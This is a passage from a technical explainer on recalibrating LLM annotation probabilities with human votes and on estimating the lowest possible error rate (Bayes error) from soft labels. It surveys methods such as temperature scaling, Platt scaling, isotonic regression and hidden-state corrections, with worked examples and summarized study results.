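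A constant skew cancels when a researcher compares two platforms, so skew that differs between them is the more serious problem. Suppose 10% of comments are hateful on both platforms, but the second has more profanity, which the LLM mistakes for hate. If the LLM overestimates hate speech by 2 percentage points on the first platform and 8 on the second, it creates a false 6-point difference. Collecting more comments would only make that difference look more certain, and the same error can bias a regression.

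Researchers therefore need to check whether the signed error changes with the variable they are studying. To compare platforms, they need human votes from both, and to study change over time, they need votes from both early and late periods. A validation sample from one platform could show a small error and still miss the 6-point difference.

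## Correcting LLM probabilities with human labels

Researchers can correct an LLM's overconfidence or skew with the same human votes that reveal it. *Recalibration* means using human-labeled items to fit a function that corrects the LLM's raw probabilities, then applying that function to items without human labels. The simplest functions have one or two parameters and take only the LLM's probabilities as input. Other methods also use features of the text or change the model itself.

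### Four ways to adjust a probability

With two categories, it helps to convert each probability q to log-odds, logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by one constant:

logit(q′) = logit(q)/T.

The researcher tries different values of T and keeps the one with the lowest average log loss. The log loss for each item is −log of the corrected probability for the category that the human chose. A T above 1 pulls every probability toward 50%, but no positive T moves a probability across 50%.

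*Platt scaling* also adds a constant:

logit(q′) = a · logit(q) + b.

This is a logistic regression of the human labels on the LLM's log-odds. The constant b shifts every probability in the same direction, so it can correct an LLM that classifies too many comments as hateful. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the researcher must first replace these probabilities with values such as 1% and 99%.

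*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the true probability never falls as the raw probability rises. The researcher sorts the items by raw probability and calculates the share of positive labels at each value. If a share is lower than the one before it, the researcher merges the two groups and uses their joint share, repeating this until no share is lower than the one before it. Ushio and colleagues prove that this method can give consistent estimates of the lowest possible error rate.

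*Per-category bias correction* compares averages. If the LLM gives category k an average probability q̄ₖ and people choose it at an average rate p̄ₖ, the bias is bₖ = q̄ₖ − p̄ₖ, and

q′ₖ ∝ qₖ − bₖ.

If an LLM gives "disapproval" an average probability of 30% and people choose it 10% of the time, the correction subtracts 20 percentage points from the LLM's probability for "disapproval" on every comment. The researcher then sets any negative probabilities to 0 and divides each comment's probabilities by their total so that they sum to 100%.

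In the following invented example, an LLM uses five different probabilities for 200 comments, and one randomly chosen person votes on each comment.

| LLM's probability | Comments | "Hateful" votes | Share | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling (T = 3.5) | Platt scaling (a = 0.64, b = −1.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 5% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| 20% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 24% | 40% | 13% |
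| 60% | 20 | 3 | 15% | 24% | 53% | 31% |
| 80% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 46% |
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The share of "hateful" votes falls from 30% to 15% between the second and third rows, so isotonic regression merges them into a single estimate of 24% (12 of 50 votes). The next row has a higher share, so it stays separate. A temperature of 3.5 corrects the last row but raises an accurate 5% estimate to 30%. Platt scaling can match both ends because it has an extra constant.

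Isotonic regression lowers the Brier score from 0.213 to 0.160. Predicting the overall share of 36% (the *base rate*) for every comment, without using the LLM, would score 0.230, so the LLM's probabilities carry information here. The 0.160 is slightly too low because it is measured on the same votes used to fit the correction. A fair test would split the comments into, say, five parts, fit the correction on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been scored once.

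Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but each step needs enough votes. Even with 50 votes, the 24% in the table has a standard error of 6 points. Temperature and Platt scaling are safer with few labels because they fit only one or two parameters.

### Fitting to votes or to majority labels

The right labels for fitting depend on what the corrected number should mean.

| Meaning of the corrected number | Human data needed to fit it |
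|---|---|
| Chance that the LLM's label matches the majority | A majority label for each item, and so several votes per item |
| Share of people who would choose each category | At least one randomly chosen vote per item |
| Chance that a factual claim is true | The verified fact, such as a biopsy result |

Fitting to majority labels minimizes

−(1/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ(majority label),

while fitting to vote shares minimizes

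−(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ p̂ᵢₖ log qᵢₖ,

where p̂ᵢₖ is the share of votes for category k on item i. For the comment that split 60 to 40, the majority loss is lowest when the LLM gives "hateful" 100%, and the vote loss is lowest at 60%.

A correction can also be fitted with one random vote per item. The log loss on that vote, averaged over annotators, equals the loss on the vote shares, so the target is the same but the data are noisier. Tao and colleagues found that temperature scaling with one vote per item matched the version fitted to full vote shares on all four of their benchmarks, though two of these used simulated votes by doctors. With a budget of 500 votes, it is therefore better to fit a correction on 500 comments with one vote each than on 100 comments with five. Testing the corrected probability for each item still requires many votes per item.

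The choice of labels can greatly change the correction. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10H, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares. With two categories, a temperature of 2.03 would turn a raw confidence of 95% into 81%, and a temperature of 3.18 would turn it into 72%.

A more flexible formula doesn't solve the problem. On the artificial dataset with the 70/30 cluster, Platt scaling fitted to majority labels left the expected calibration error (ECE) against individual votes as high as temperature scaling did. So did replacing each score with the average majority label in its group.

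Tao and colleagues also tested *Dirichlet calibration*, a version of Platt scaling for several categories in which each corrected probability depends on all the raw ones. When fitted to majority labels, this more flexible method consistently matched individual votes less well than temperature scaling did. Fitting it to vote shares instead cut the ECE by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling fitted to majority labels.

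One proposal for projects that have only majority labels is to soften those labels according to the model's own confidence. This cut the ECE by between 9% and 77%. The method relies on confidence to show where people disagree, which is risky for tasks such as emotion labeling, where LLM uncertainty tracked human disagreement only weakly.

### A modest gain on emotion labels

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* tests three of these corrections on its 2,000 Reddit comments, using five-fold cross-validation. The table shows the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) from the annotators' vote shares.

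| Correction | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.453 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.546 | 0.562 | 0.572 | 0.449 |
| Per-category bias correction | 0.505 | 0.559 | 0.518 | 0.487 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the JSD by 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 14% for Llama. For these three models, it improved the match on 62% to 64% of comments. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the JSD by 4%. Qwen's average rates were already fairly close to people's, so the correction had less systematic bias to remove. Isotonic regression also minimizes squared error in each category separately, which doesn't guarantee a lower JSD for the whole distribution.

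Every corrected LLM did much worse than the fine-tuned RoBERTa model, which had a JSD of 0.299. These corrections can change how often an LLM selects "approval", but they can't make it better at recognizing which comments express approval.

### When every corrected score is nearly the same

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) audited eight LLMs on 14 social-science constructs, including politeness, formality, offensiveness and argument quality. The models rated each text from 0 to 100, and a rating counted as correct if it fell within a set tolerance of the human rating, such as 10 points. Confidence was supposed to be the chance that the LLM's rating was correct, not the share of people who would give that rating.

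The audit compared four kinds of confidence:

- Verbalized confidence had an ECE between 0.342 and 0.540, depending on the model.
- Repeated sampling used the share of sampled ratings that fell in the densest part of the scale. On smaller samples of the data, its ECE was worse than that of verbalized confidence for seven of the eight models.
- P(True), tested on the four open models, had an ECE between 0.357 and 0.693.
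- The geometric mean of the token probabilities in the written rating did best on those four models, with an ECE between 0.180 and 0.228.

Models that rank texts well can still have unreliable confidence. GPT-5-mini's ratings had the highest average rank correlation with human ratings, 0.605, but its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.466.

Wang and colleagues then fitted corrections on 1,000 labeled items per dataset, for nine datasets. The table shows average results for verbalized confidence.

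| Model | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | ECE, temperature | Brier, raw | Brier, Platt | Brier, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.533 | 0.031 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.403 | 0.023 | 0.251 | 0.376 | 0.161 | 0.258 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.431 | 0.024 | 0.212 | 0.419 | 0.193 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.517 | 0.018 | 0.225 | 0.493 | 0.179 | 0.250 |

Platt scaling nearly eliminated the ECE, but often by giving almost every rating the same confidence, close to the overall share of correct ratings. Wang and colleagues call this "resolution collapse" and consider temperature scaling "strictly superior" because it preserves the ranking of the scores.

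Their own results favor Platt scaling, which has the lower average Brier score for every model and every kind of confidence they tested. The Brier scores after temperature scaling are close to 0.25, the score for stating 50% every time. This is probably because the models were usually more than 50% confident but right less than half the time. Temperature scaling can't move a probability across 50%, so the best it can do is move them all to about 50%. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking of the probabilities as long as a is positive, so it doesn't lose the information that temperature scaling keeps.

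A comparison with the base rate shows how much information that is. If all the temperature-scaled scores are near 50%, their ECE is roughly the distance between 50% and the share of correct ratings, so the ECE can be used to estimate that share. The estimates below are for GPT-5-mini's verbalized confidence.

| Construct | Share of correct ratings | Brier, base rate every time | Brier, Platt | Brier, temperature |
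|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | 4% | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.251 |
| Hate speech | 9% | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.252 |
| Politeness | 12% | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.251 |
| Emotional arousal | 13% | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.251 |
| Formality | 39% | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.251 |

Platt scaling does about as well as always predicting the base rate. The collapse is therefore mostly accurate, because GPT-5-mini's confidence contained almost no information about which ratings were correct. Neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling makes such scores useful for choosing which ratings to trust. In the same paper, keeping only high-confidence ratings distorted a regression about monetary policy. The monetary-policy sentences were the only dataset where temperature scaling often matched Platt scaling, because the models' accuracy there was closer to 50%.

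A mismatch between rating scales probably also contributes to the low accuracy on hate speech. GPT-5-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.627 with the human scores, so it ranked the comments fairly well. But the human scores were a continuous measure rescaled to 0–100, and an LLM can't predict where a harmless comment falls on that scale. Fitting the LLM's ratings to the human scale first might improve accuracy more than correcting its confidence.

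Wang and colleagues also trained a small language model, BERT, on the output of GPT-5-nano. They divided the scale into 10 or 11 classes, gave the class containing the LLM's rating a probability equal to its stated confidence, and split the rest equally among the other classes. If the LLM was 80% confident in one of 10 classes, each of the other nine got 2.2%, however far it was from the chosen class.

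Averaged over nine datasets, the ECE fell from 0.403 for GPT-5-nano to 0.228 for the distilled BERT, and the Brier score fell from 0.376 to 0.248. Distillation has the advantage that its training targets require no human labels. But BERT's average Brier score is about what always stating 50% would give, and on hate speech its score was worse, at 0.363. Platt scaling, which does use human labels, lowered GPT-5-nano's Brier score to 0.161. The comparison is not exact, because BERT's confidence refers to its own ratings, but it gives little reason to choose distillation if some human labels are available.

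### Using features of the text

The two-category formulas above always give the same corrected probability to comments with the same raw probability. If an LLM gives 70% to both a sincere threat and a joke between friends, no choice of T, a or b can separate them. Calibration tests miss this grouping loss, and reducing it requires information other than the score.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, add such information with a statistical model called Bridge. It assumes that people and the LLM respond to the same underlying quality, but that features such as the length of an answer also affect the LLM's score. With two categories, the correction is

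logit(q′) = (logit(q) − γ·X)/β − α,

where X contains the features and γ measures how much each one shifts the LLM's score relative to people's. Without features, this is Platt scaling with a = 1/β and b = −α. For ratings with more levels, Bridge first summarizes the LLM's probabilities as a single score, then fits an ordered logistic regression with a separate threshold between each pair of neighboring ratings.

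Bridge works with commercial models because it needs only token probabilities or repeated samples. Maia Polo and colleagues tested it on six LLM judges with 20 to 320 human labels, using one dataset of ratings of chatbot answers and one of people's choices between two answers. Even without features, Bridge improved accuracy, calibration and log loss over the raw probabilities. It beat an ordinary logistic regression on the ratings and at least matched it on the choices. Putting up to 80 labeled examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt helped only slightly.

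Relative to other answers, all six LLM judges scored long answers lower than people did. When choosing between answers, they also undervalued creative and engaging ones and overvalued bold text. GPT-4.1's length coefficient for these choices was −0.54. In a simple two-way choice with β = 1 and α = 0, correcting for length would raise an answer's probability of winning from 50% to 63% if it were one standard deviation longer than the other answer.

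Most of the improvement in predictions came without the features, so the features are more useful for diagnosing skew than for removing it. The coefficients also describe associations, not causes. People may prefer something long answers tend to contain, such as more detail, rather than length itself.

### Training a judge to predict votes

*Fine-tuning* a model changes its internal weights, so it can improve the judgments themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two open models to state the probability that people would prefer the second of two chatbot answers. They compared two ways of spending about 50,000 votes. In one, the model learned to reproduce the vote shares for 5,000 pairs of answers with 10 votes each. In the other, it saw 50,000 pairs with one vote each and learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

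1 − (p − y)²,

where p is its stated probability and y is 1 if the voter preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise. The penalty, (p − y)², is the Brier score for a single vote, so the best strategy is to state the true vote share, even though the model never sees more than one vote per pair.

The table shows the mean squared error against the shares of 10 votes, and how often the model chose the same answer after the two answers switched places.

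| Method | Error, Gemma 2 9B | Error, Qwen2.5-7B | Same choice, Gemma | Same choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.126 | 0.182 | 73% | 50% |
| Token probabilities, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 | 80% | 65% |
| Trained on 5,000 pairs, 10 votes each | 0.097 | 0.114 | 84% | 83% |
| Trained on 50,000 pairs, one vote each | 0.076 | 0.089 | 89% | 90% |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the effect of answer order, which temperature scaling can't remove. But for Gemma, temperature scaling beat the model trained on vote shares and had the lowest ECE, so it is worth trying before any fine-tuning.

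Li and colleagues conclude that a budget is better spent on many pairs with one vote each than on fewer pairs with 10 votes each. That is plausible, but they changed the training method along with the number of pairs, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

The bigger problem is that the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, and simulated respondents often vary in different ways than real people do. The results show that the method can teach one LLM to predict another's votes. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had judged. The Gemma model trained on single votes agreed with the expert majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This supports the model's choice of labels but doesn't test whether its probabilities match the split among people.

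### Correcting the model's hidden state

As an LLM processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which the next layer uses. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, leave the model's weights alone and add a small correction to the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h + αVa(x).

V contains a few directions, usually eight, in which the hidden state can move. The coefficients a(x) determine how far it moves along each direction for item x, and α scales the whole correction. A linear function calculates a(x) from the hidden state and the model's original scores for each rating. Training adjusts V and this function until the last layer's probabilities fit individual human ratings. The method can treat two items differently even when the model gives them the same probabilities, which a formula applied to the output can't do.

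They tested it on 14 tasks, including rating summaries, judging chatbot answers and natural language inference. They measured the Jensen–Shannon *distance* with natural logarithms. Its maximum is 0.83, so the figures are not comparable with the JSD values for emotions.

| Method, Qwen2.5-7B | Mean distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
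| Hidden-state correction | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on human distributions | 0.338 |

On 13 of the 14 tasks, the hidden-state correction beat every method that adjusts only the output. Across four models, it beat the best such method in 46 of 52 comparisons. Still, Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts only the output, achieved most of the gain. Some of that gain comes from learning the base rates. On the task of rating summaries for consistency, about 85% of expert ratings were 5 out of 5, and Dirichlet calibration cut the distance from 0.772 to 0.209.

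Base rates can't account for all of the hidden-state correction's improvement. On the 11 tasks with ordered ratings, the correction raised the average rank correlation with people's mean ratings from 0.449 to 0.579, so it also made the model better at predicting which answers people rate higher. When Lyu and colleagues calculated the ideal correction for each test item from that item's own human ratings, the mean distance fell to 0.179. One layer is therefore flexible enough to produce much better distributions, and the hard part is predicting the right correction for an item that nobody has rated.

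The method trains about 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for the fine-tuned version. On a large set of helpfulness ratings, the whole procedure was faster than fine-tuning, taking about 189 minutes instead of 210 to 240. On ChaosNLI it was slower, as fitting the correction took 238 minutes and fine-tuning took 111. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial LLMs.

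### How many labels, and for which task?

Lyu and colleagues also tested smaller training sets and corrections taken from other tasks. The table shows errors against individual ratings. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Training data | No correction | Dirichlet calibration | Hidden-state correction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot skills, 100 items | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
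| Coherence of summaries, 100 items | 1.095 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| Sentiment, 100 items | 0.728 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| Sentiment, 1,000 items | 0.728 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |
| Seven rating tasks, full data from the same task | 1.096 | 0.489 | 0.473 | 0.450 |
| Seven rating tasks, data from another task | 1.096 | 0.732 | 0.850 | 0.786 |

With 100 training items, Dirichlet calibration was best on two of the three tasks. With 1,000, fine-tuning was clearly ahead. The hidden-state correction used more than 100 labels even in the 100-item comparison, because it also needed separate labeled validation items (3,707 for sentiment) to set the stopping point for training and the strength of the correction.

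Corrections fitted on one task still helped on average when applied to another, but they lost much of their benefit. The simplest method transferred best. The hidden-state correction worked almost perfectly when it was trained on the fluency of summaries and applied to their consistency, two criteria on which most ratings were 5. On some other pairs of tasks, it made the results worse than no correction. A correction fitted to one codebook, group of annotators or type of text therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another. About 100 new items can be enough to fit a simple correction from scratch.

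## Estimating the lowest possible error rate from soft labels

If 60% of annotators call a comment hateful, no classifier can match a randomly chosen annotator on it more than 60% of the time. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a task. A developer can use it to tell whether a model that errs on 25% of comments has room to improve. It can also help detect leaked test data, because a model with an error rate below the Bayes error may have seen the test answers during training. Calibrated probabilities alone are not enough to estimate the Bayes error.

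### From probabilities to an error rate

A classifier that answers "hateful" is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and one that answers "not hateful" is wrong with probability η(x). The best classifier picks the answer with the smaller chance of error, so averaging over all comments gives

Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))].

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, turn this formula directly into an estimator. With a soft label cᵢ for each of n items, the estimate is

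(1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ).

If the soft labels equal η(x), the estimate is correct on average, and with 1,000 items it has at least a 95% chance of being within 2.2 percentage points of the truth. Calculating it doesn't require a trained model or the items themselves, so a hospital could do it without sharing patient records.

The result depends on what counts as an error. If y is a random annotator's answer, contested comments raise the Bayes error. If y is the majority label of a very large crowd, the comment determines y, so the Bayes error is zero however much people disagree.

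In the following invented example, an overconfident LLM supplies the soft labels.

| Comment | True η | Smaller side | LLM's probability | Smaller side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 0.25 | | 0.0475 |

The LLM picks the best answer for every comment, but its overconfident probabilities imply a lowest possible error rate of 5% when the true figure is 25%. A developer whose classifier errs 25% of the time would conclude that it could improve by 20 points, when it can't improve at all. Underconfident probabilities make the estimate too high, so a model that legitimately achieves a lower error rate could look as if it had been trained on the test answers.

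Ishida and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary neural networks. When they trained a classifier on hard labels and put its own probabilities into the formula, the estimate was too low on three of four artificial datasets. They attribute this to overconfidence. Training on soft labels avoided the problem.

### Few votes also make a task look easier

The estimate based on vote shares is too low on average, even though the shares themselves are correct on average. Suppose people are evenly split on a comment, so that η = 0.5, and three of them vote. The smaller share is 0 when the votes are unanimous, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1/3 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25, half the correct figure. With one vote per comment, the estimate is always 0.

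| True η | 3 votes | 5 votes | 10 votes | 50 votes | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.377 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.298 | 0.353 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Adding more comments does not remove this bias. When the more likely answer for each item is known, Ishida and colleagues correct the bias by averaging the share of votes for the other answer. But knowing the more likely answer for every item means knowing what the best classifier would predict. If an LLM supplies those answers and gets some wrong, the result is the LLM's error rate against individual votes, which is an upper limit on the Bayes error.

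Two votes per comment are enough to give a rough range for the Bayes error. The chance that two random annotators disagree is 2η(1 − η), which lies between min(η, 1 − η) and twice that value. If D is the share of comments on which the two votes differ, the Bayes error is therefore between D/2 and D. For the four comments in the example, D would be 0.35 on average, which gives a range of 0.175 to 0.35. The overconfident LLM's estimate of 0.0475 is far below this range. The LLM's hard labels are wrong on 25% of votes, which lowers the top of the range to 0.25.

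Ushio and colleagues work out how large the bias from m votes per item can be. They prove that

−E[min(L(η)/m, √(π/(2m)))] ≤ bias ≤ 0, where L(η) = η(1 − η)/|2η − 1|.

For clear items, L(η) is small and the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Near an even split, L(η) becomes very large, so the second term sets the limit on the bias, and the bias may shrink only in proportion to 1/√m. Quadrupling the number of votes then halves the limit.

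Their example is a two-category version of CIFAR-10 (animal or not) with 10,000 images and about 50 votes each. The new bound limits the bias to 0.00276. By their calculation, the earlier bound from Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is useless because a two-category Bayes error can't exceed 0.5.

The 0.00276 figure depends on the task being extremely easy. The formula needs an upper limit on the Bayes error, for which Ushio and colleagues use the 0.05% error rate of a strong image classifier. For a task on which the best known classifier errs 20% of the time, the same formula would give about 0.11, even with 50 votes per item. The 0.05% also comes from the original CIFAR-10 labels, not from the CIFAR-10H votes on the shrunken images, so 0.00276 is better treated as an example of the formula than as a result for those votes.

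### Calibrated labels can still be badly wrong

Ushio and colleagues show that recalibrating the LLM isn't enough, even if the calibration is perfect. Suppose half of all items belong to each class and the classes never overlap, so the best possible classifier makes no errors and the Bayes error is 0. A program that outputs 0.5 for every item is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs give a Bayes error estimate of 0.5, the highest possible value.

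A calibrated model's scores can also overstate the lowest possible error rate in less extreme cases. For example, the calibrated cancer model gives 0.6 to a group in which half the patients certainly have cancer and the other half each have a 20% chance of it. That score implies an error rate of 0.4, but the best classifier would make no errors on the first half and err on 20% of the second, for an overall rate of 0.1.

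With perfectly calibrated labels, the estimate can be too high but not too low, because clear items with different answers may share an intermediate score that makes them look uncertain. Recalibrating an overconfident LLM may therefore turn an estimate that is far too low into one that is far too high. If the corrected scores all equal the base rate, as they nearly did for some of the LLM ratings of politeness and formality, the estimate is just the error rate of always guessing the more common category.

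### When the right order is enough

The LLM in the example gets every probability wrong, but it puts the four comments in the correct order. Ushio and colleagues prove that this can be sufficient. Suppose each soft label equals f(η), where f is any increasing function, and every item also has one hard label drawn from the true posterior, such as one random person's vote. Isotonic regression of the hard labels on the soft labels then gives corrected probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Bayes error estimated from them differs from the true value by at most

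C(n^(−1/3) + √(log(1/δ)/n)).

The difference goes to zero as n grows. Halving the first term takes eight times as many items. The theorem gives no value for the constant C, so a researcher can't use it to work out how many votes to buy.

The LLM's scores only need to put the comments in the right order. If they do, η never falls along a list sorted by score. Since η can rise by at most 1 in total, it must stay almost constant over most short stretches of a list of thousands. The single votes within such a stretch resemble repeated votes on one comment, so their average estimates η. Isotonic regression finds these stretches and uses the LLM's scores only for sorting, so changing a score from 0.6 to 0.9 has no effect if the order stays the same. An error of 0.01 in η changes min(η, 1 − η) by at most 0.01, so accurate estimates of η give an accurate estimate of the lowest possible error rate.

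Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comments of each of the four kinds in the example, with one vote per comment. About 60% of the votes will be "hateful" for comments the LLM scored at 0.90, about 70% for those at 0.95, 90% for those at 0.99 and 20% for those at 0.03. Replacing the LLM's scores with these shares brings the estimate back to about 0.25.

A second theorem allows for random noise. If the soft label is f(η) plus noise with standard deviation σ, the possible error gains a term proportional to σ that does not shrink with more items. For an LLM sampled 20 times per comment, σ could be as high as 0.11. This theorem also requires f to rise at some minimum rate everywhere, because where f is nearly flat, small fluctuations in the score correspond to large differences in η. An LLM that answers "95%" to nearly everything comes close to violating this requirement. If it gives exactly the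 same score to comments with different η, it also breaks the first theorem's condition.

### Tests with human soft labels

Ushio and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, two image datasets, ChaosNLI, and peer reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The soft labels for the real datasets came from human votes or reviewers' scores. None came from an LLM, although the paper names LLM labels as a possible application.

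Ushio and colleagues distorted the known probabilities in the artificial data in various ways, and isotonic regression recovered good estimates each time. Ishida and colleagues had already tested whether the strong classifier beat the uncorrected CIFAR-10H estimate because it had memorized test images. Its error stayed below the estimate on a version of the test set without duplicates of training images and on a newly collected test set. When they scored it against random votes from CIFAR-10H instead of the original labels, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly higher. The mismatch between the two sets of labels was therefore a better explanation than memorization. Ushio and colleagues got a far more plausible estimate by using isotonic regression on the original labels.

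For ICLR, they used 32,829 submissions from 2017 to 2025. The soft label was the average reviewer score, rescaled from 0 to 1, and the hard label was the decision to accept or reject. Ishida and colleagues had earlier analyzed the conference using Platt scaling and estimated Bayes errors between 6.8% (2017) and 9.6% (2022).

Ushio and colleagues describe this quantity as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. This claim is too strong, because the data record the conference's decisions, not the quality of the papers. The estimate also uses only the average score, and someone who read the reviews might predict the decisions better. In that case, the true Bayes error is lower than the estimate.

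Nobody knows the Bayes error of a real dataset, so the researchers used an indirect test called FeeBee. It replaces a share ρ of the hard labels with coin flips, which changes the Bayes error to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ) times its original value. The original value lies between 0 and the error rate of a known classifier, so the new one must fall within a known range. FeeBee penalizes an estimator whenever its estimate falls outside that range. The table shows average penalties in percentage points, and lower is better. SNLI, MNLI and AbductiveNLI are the three parts of ChaosNLI, with about 1,500 to 1,600 items each.

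| Correction | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SNLI | MNLI | AbductiveNLI | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.307 | 0.240 | 0.292 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.013 |
| Platt scaling | 0.278 | 0.262 | 0.305 | 0.154 | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| Averages within 100 groups | 0.329 | 0.373 | 0.714 | 0.666 | 0.813 | 0.056 |
| Beta calibration | 2.396 | 8.796 | 1.392 | 0.380 | 5.400 | 0.012 |

Platt scaling, the safer choice when labels are scarce, isn't covered by the theorems but did as well as isotonic regression. Beta calibration, a three-parameter formula, did badly on most datasets. In an artificial test, it did badly even when its formula exactly matched the distortion, and when the soft labels were overconfident, adding more votes per item made its estimates worse.

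The low ICLR penalties are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. The known classifier there was a reviewer who rejects every paper, which leaves a wide range of acceptable estimates. The test also can't distinguish between two estimates within that range.

A plain error rate says little when one category is rare. If 10% of comments are hateful, a program that never answers "hateful" errs only 10% of the time. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the method to the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates within the two classes. With θ as the share of positive items, its lowest possible value is

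E[½ min(η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ))].

In a test on 10,000 artificial items, 20% of them positive, corrected estimates were close to the true lowest possible error rate of 7.9%, whether the soft labels were overconfident or underconfident. *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2024) also uses soft labels, to estimate how often the best classifier raises a false alarm. All of these results are for two categories, so they don't directly apply to the 28 labels in GoEmotions.

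### Do LLMs rank items well enough?

In another test on artificial data, Ushio and colleagues scrambled the order of the soft labels. The estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true values when fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order, and they got worse as that share rose. This threshold comes from one dataset, so it is a rough guide.

The evidence suggests that LLMs fall well short of it. In the audit by Wang, Deng and Yang, GPT-5-mini's hate speech ratings had a rank correlation of 0.627 with human scores. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, the model put about 28% of pairs in the wrong order. Noise in the human scores explains some of this, but probably not a tenfold difference.

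Entropy is also informative, because with two categories it rises and falls together with min(η, 1 − η). The LLMs in the emotion study tracked human entropy only weakly. Even after Kohli trained DeBERTa on vote shares, its rank correlation with human entropy was just 0.61 on ChaosNLI, a three-category task. Wang and Li found that people agreed more about bias in news sentences when an LLM's probabilities were more concentrated. This held for two models, but for Qwen3-32B the relationship was weaker and agreement did not rise steadily.

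Skew is a particular threat because the theorem requires the same function f for every item. If an LLM mistakes profanity for hate, it may rank a friendly comment full of swearing that 10% of people find hateful above a politely worded slur that 60% find hateful, and no increasing function can correct that ranking. Ushio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 follow-up that the method does not cover arbitrary distortions that depend on the item. A researcher who knows the cause can fit separate corrections for comments with and without profanity, but needs enough votes for each group.

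### Checking the order with repeated votes

The most direct way to check the LLM's ranking is to collect many votes on a few hundred random comments and compute the rank correlation between the LLM's scores and the vote shares. Noise in the votes lowers this correlation even for a perfect LLM, so the researcher should also split the votes on each comment into two halves and correlate the vote shares of the halves. If the LLM's scores correlate with one half about as well as the other half does, the test has found no sign of a ranking problem.

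A cheaper check needs only two votes per comment, from randomly chosen annotators. If f is strictly increasing, all comments with the same score have the same η. If a share p of the votes in such a group are "hateful", the two votes should differ on a share 2p(1 − p) of the comments. Less disagreement means the LLM has given the same score to comments that people view differently.

Suppose an LLM gives 200 comments a score of 90%, and 60% of the votes on them are "hateful". If η is 0.6 for every comment, the two votes on each comment should differ for about 48% of the comments, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If half the comments are hateful to everyone and the other half to only 20% of people, the votes should differ for about 16%. Half the difference between 48% and 16% is 0.16, which is the variance of η within the group and also its grouping loss. In this second case,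 isotonic regression would give a lowest possible error rate of 0.4 for the group, but the true value is 0.1. The range based on disagreement, 0.08 to 0.16, contains the true value and is calculated without the LLM.

The Bayes error is a single number for a whole dataset, so estimating it doesn't require a soft label for every item. Fifty votes on each of 500 random comments (25,000 votes) would estimate it directly, with a sampling error of at most about 3 points at 95% confidence plus the small downward bias from the limited number of votes. Two votes on each of 1,000 comments would take only 2,000 votes and still give a range. An LLM is worth adding if it passes the ranking check and the range from human votes alone is too wide to make the decision.

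## Using LLM probabilities in statistical estimates and training

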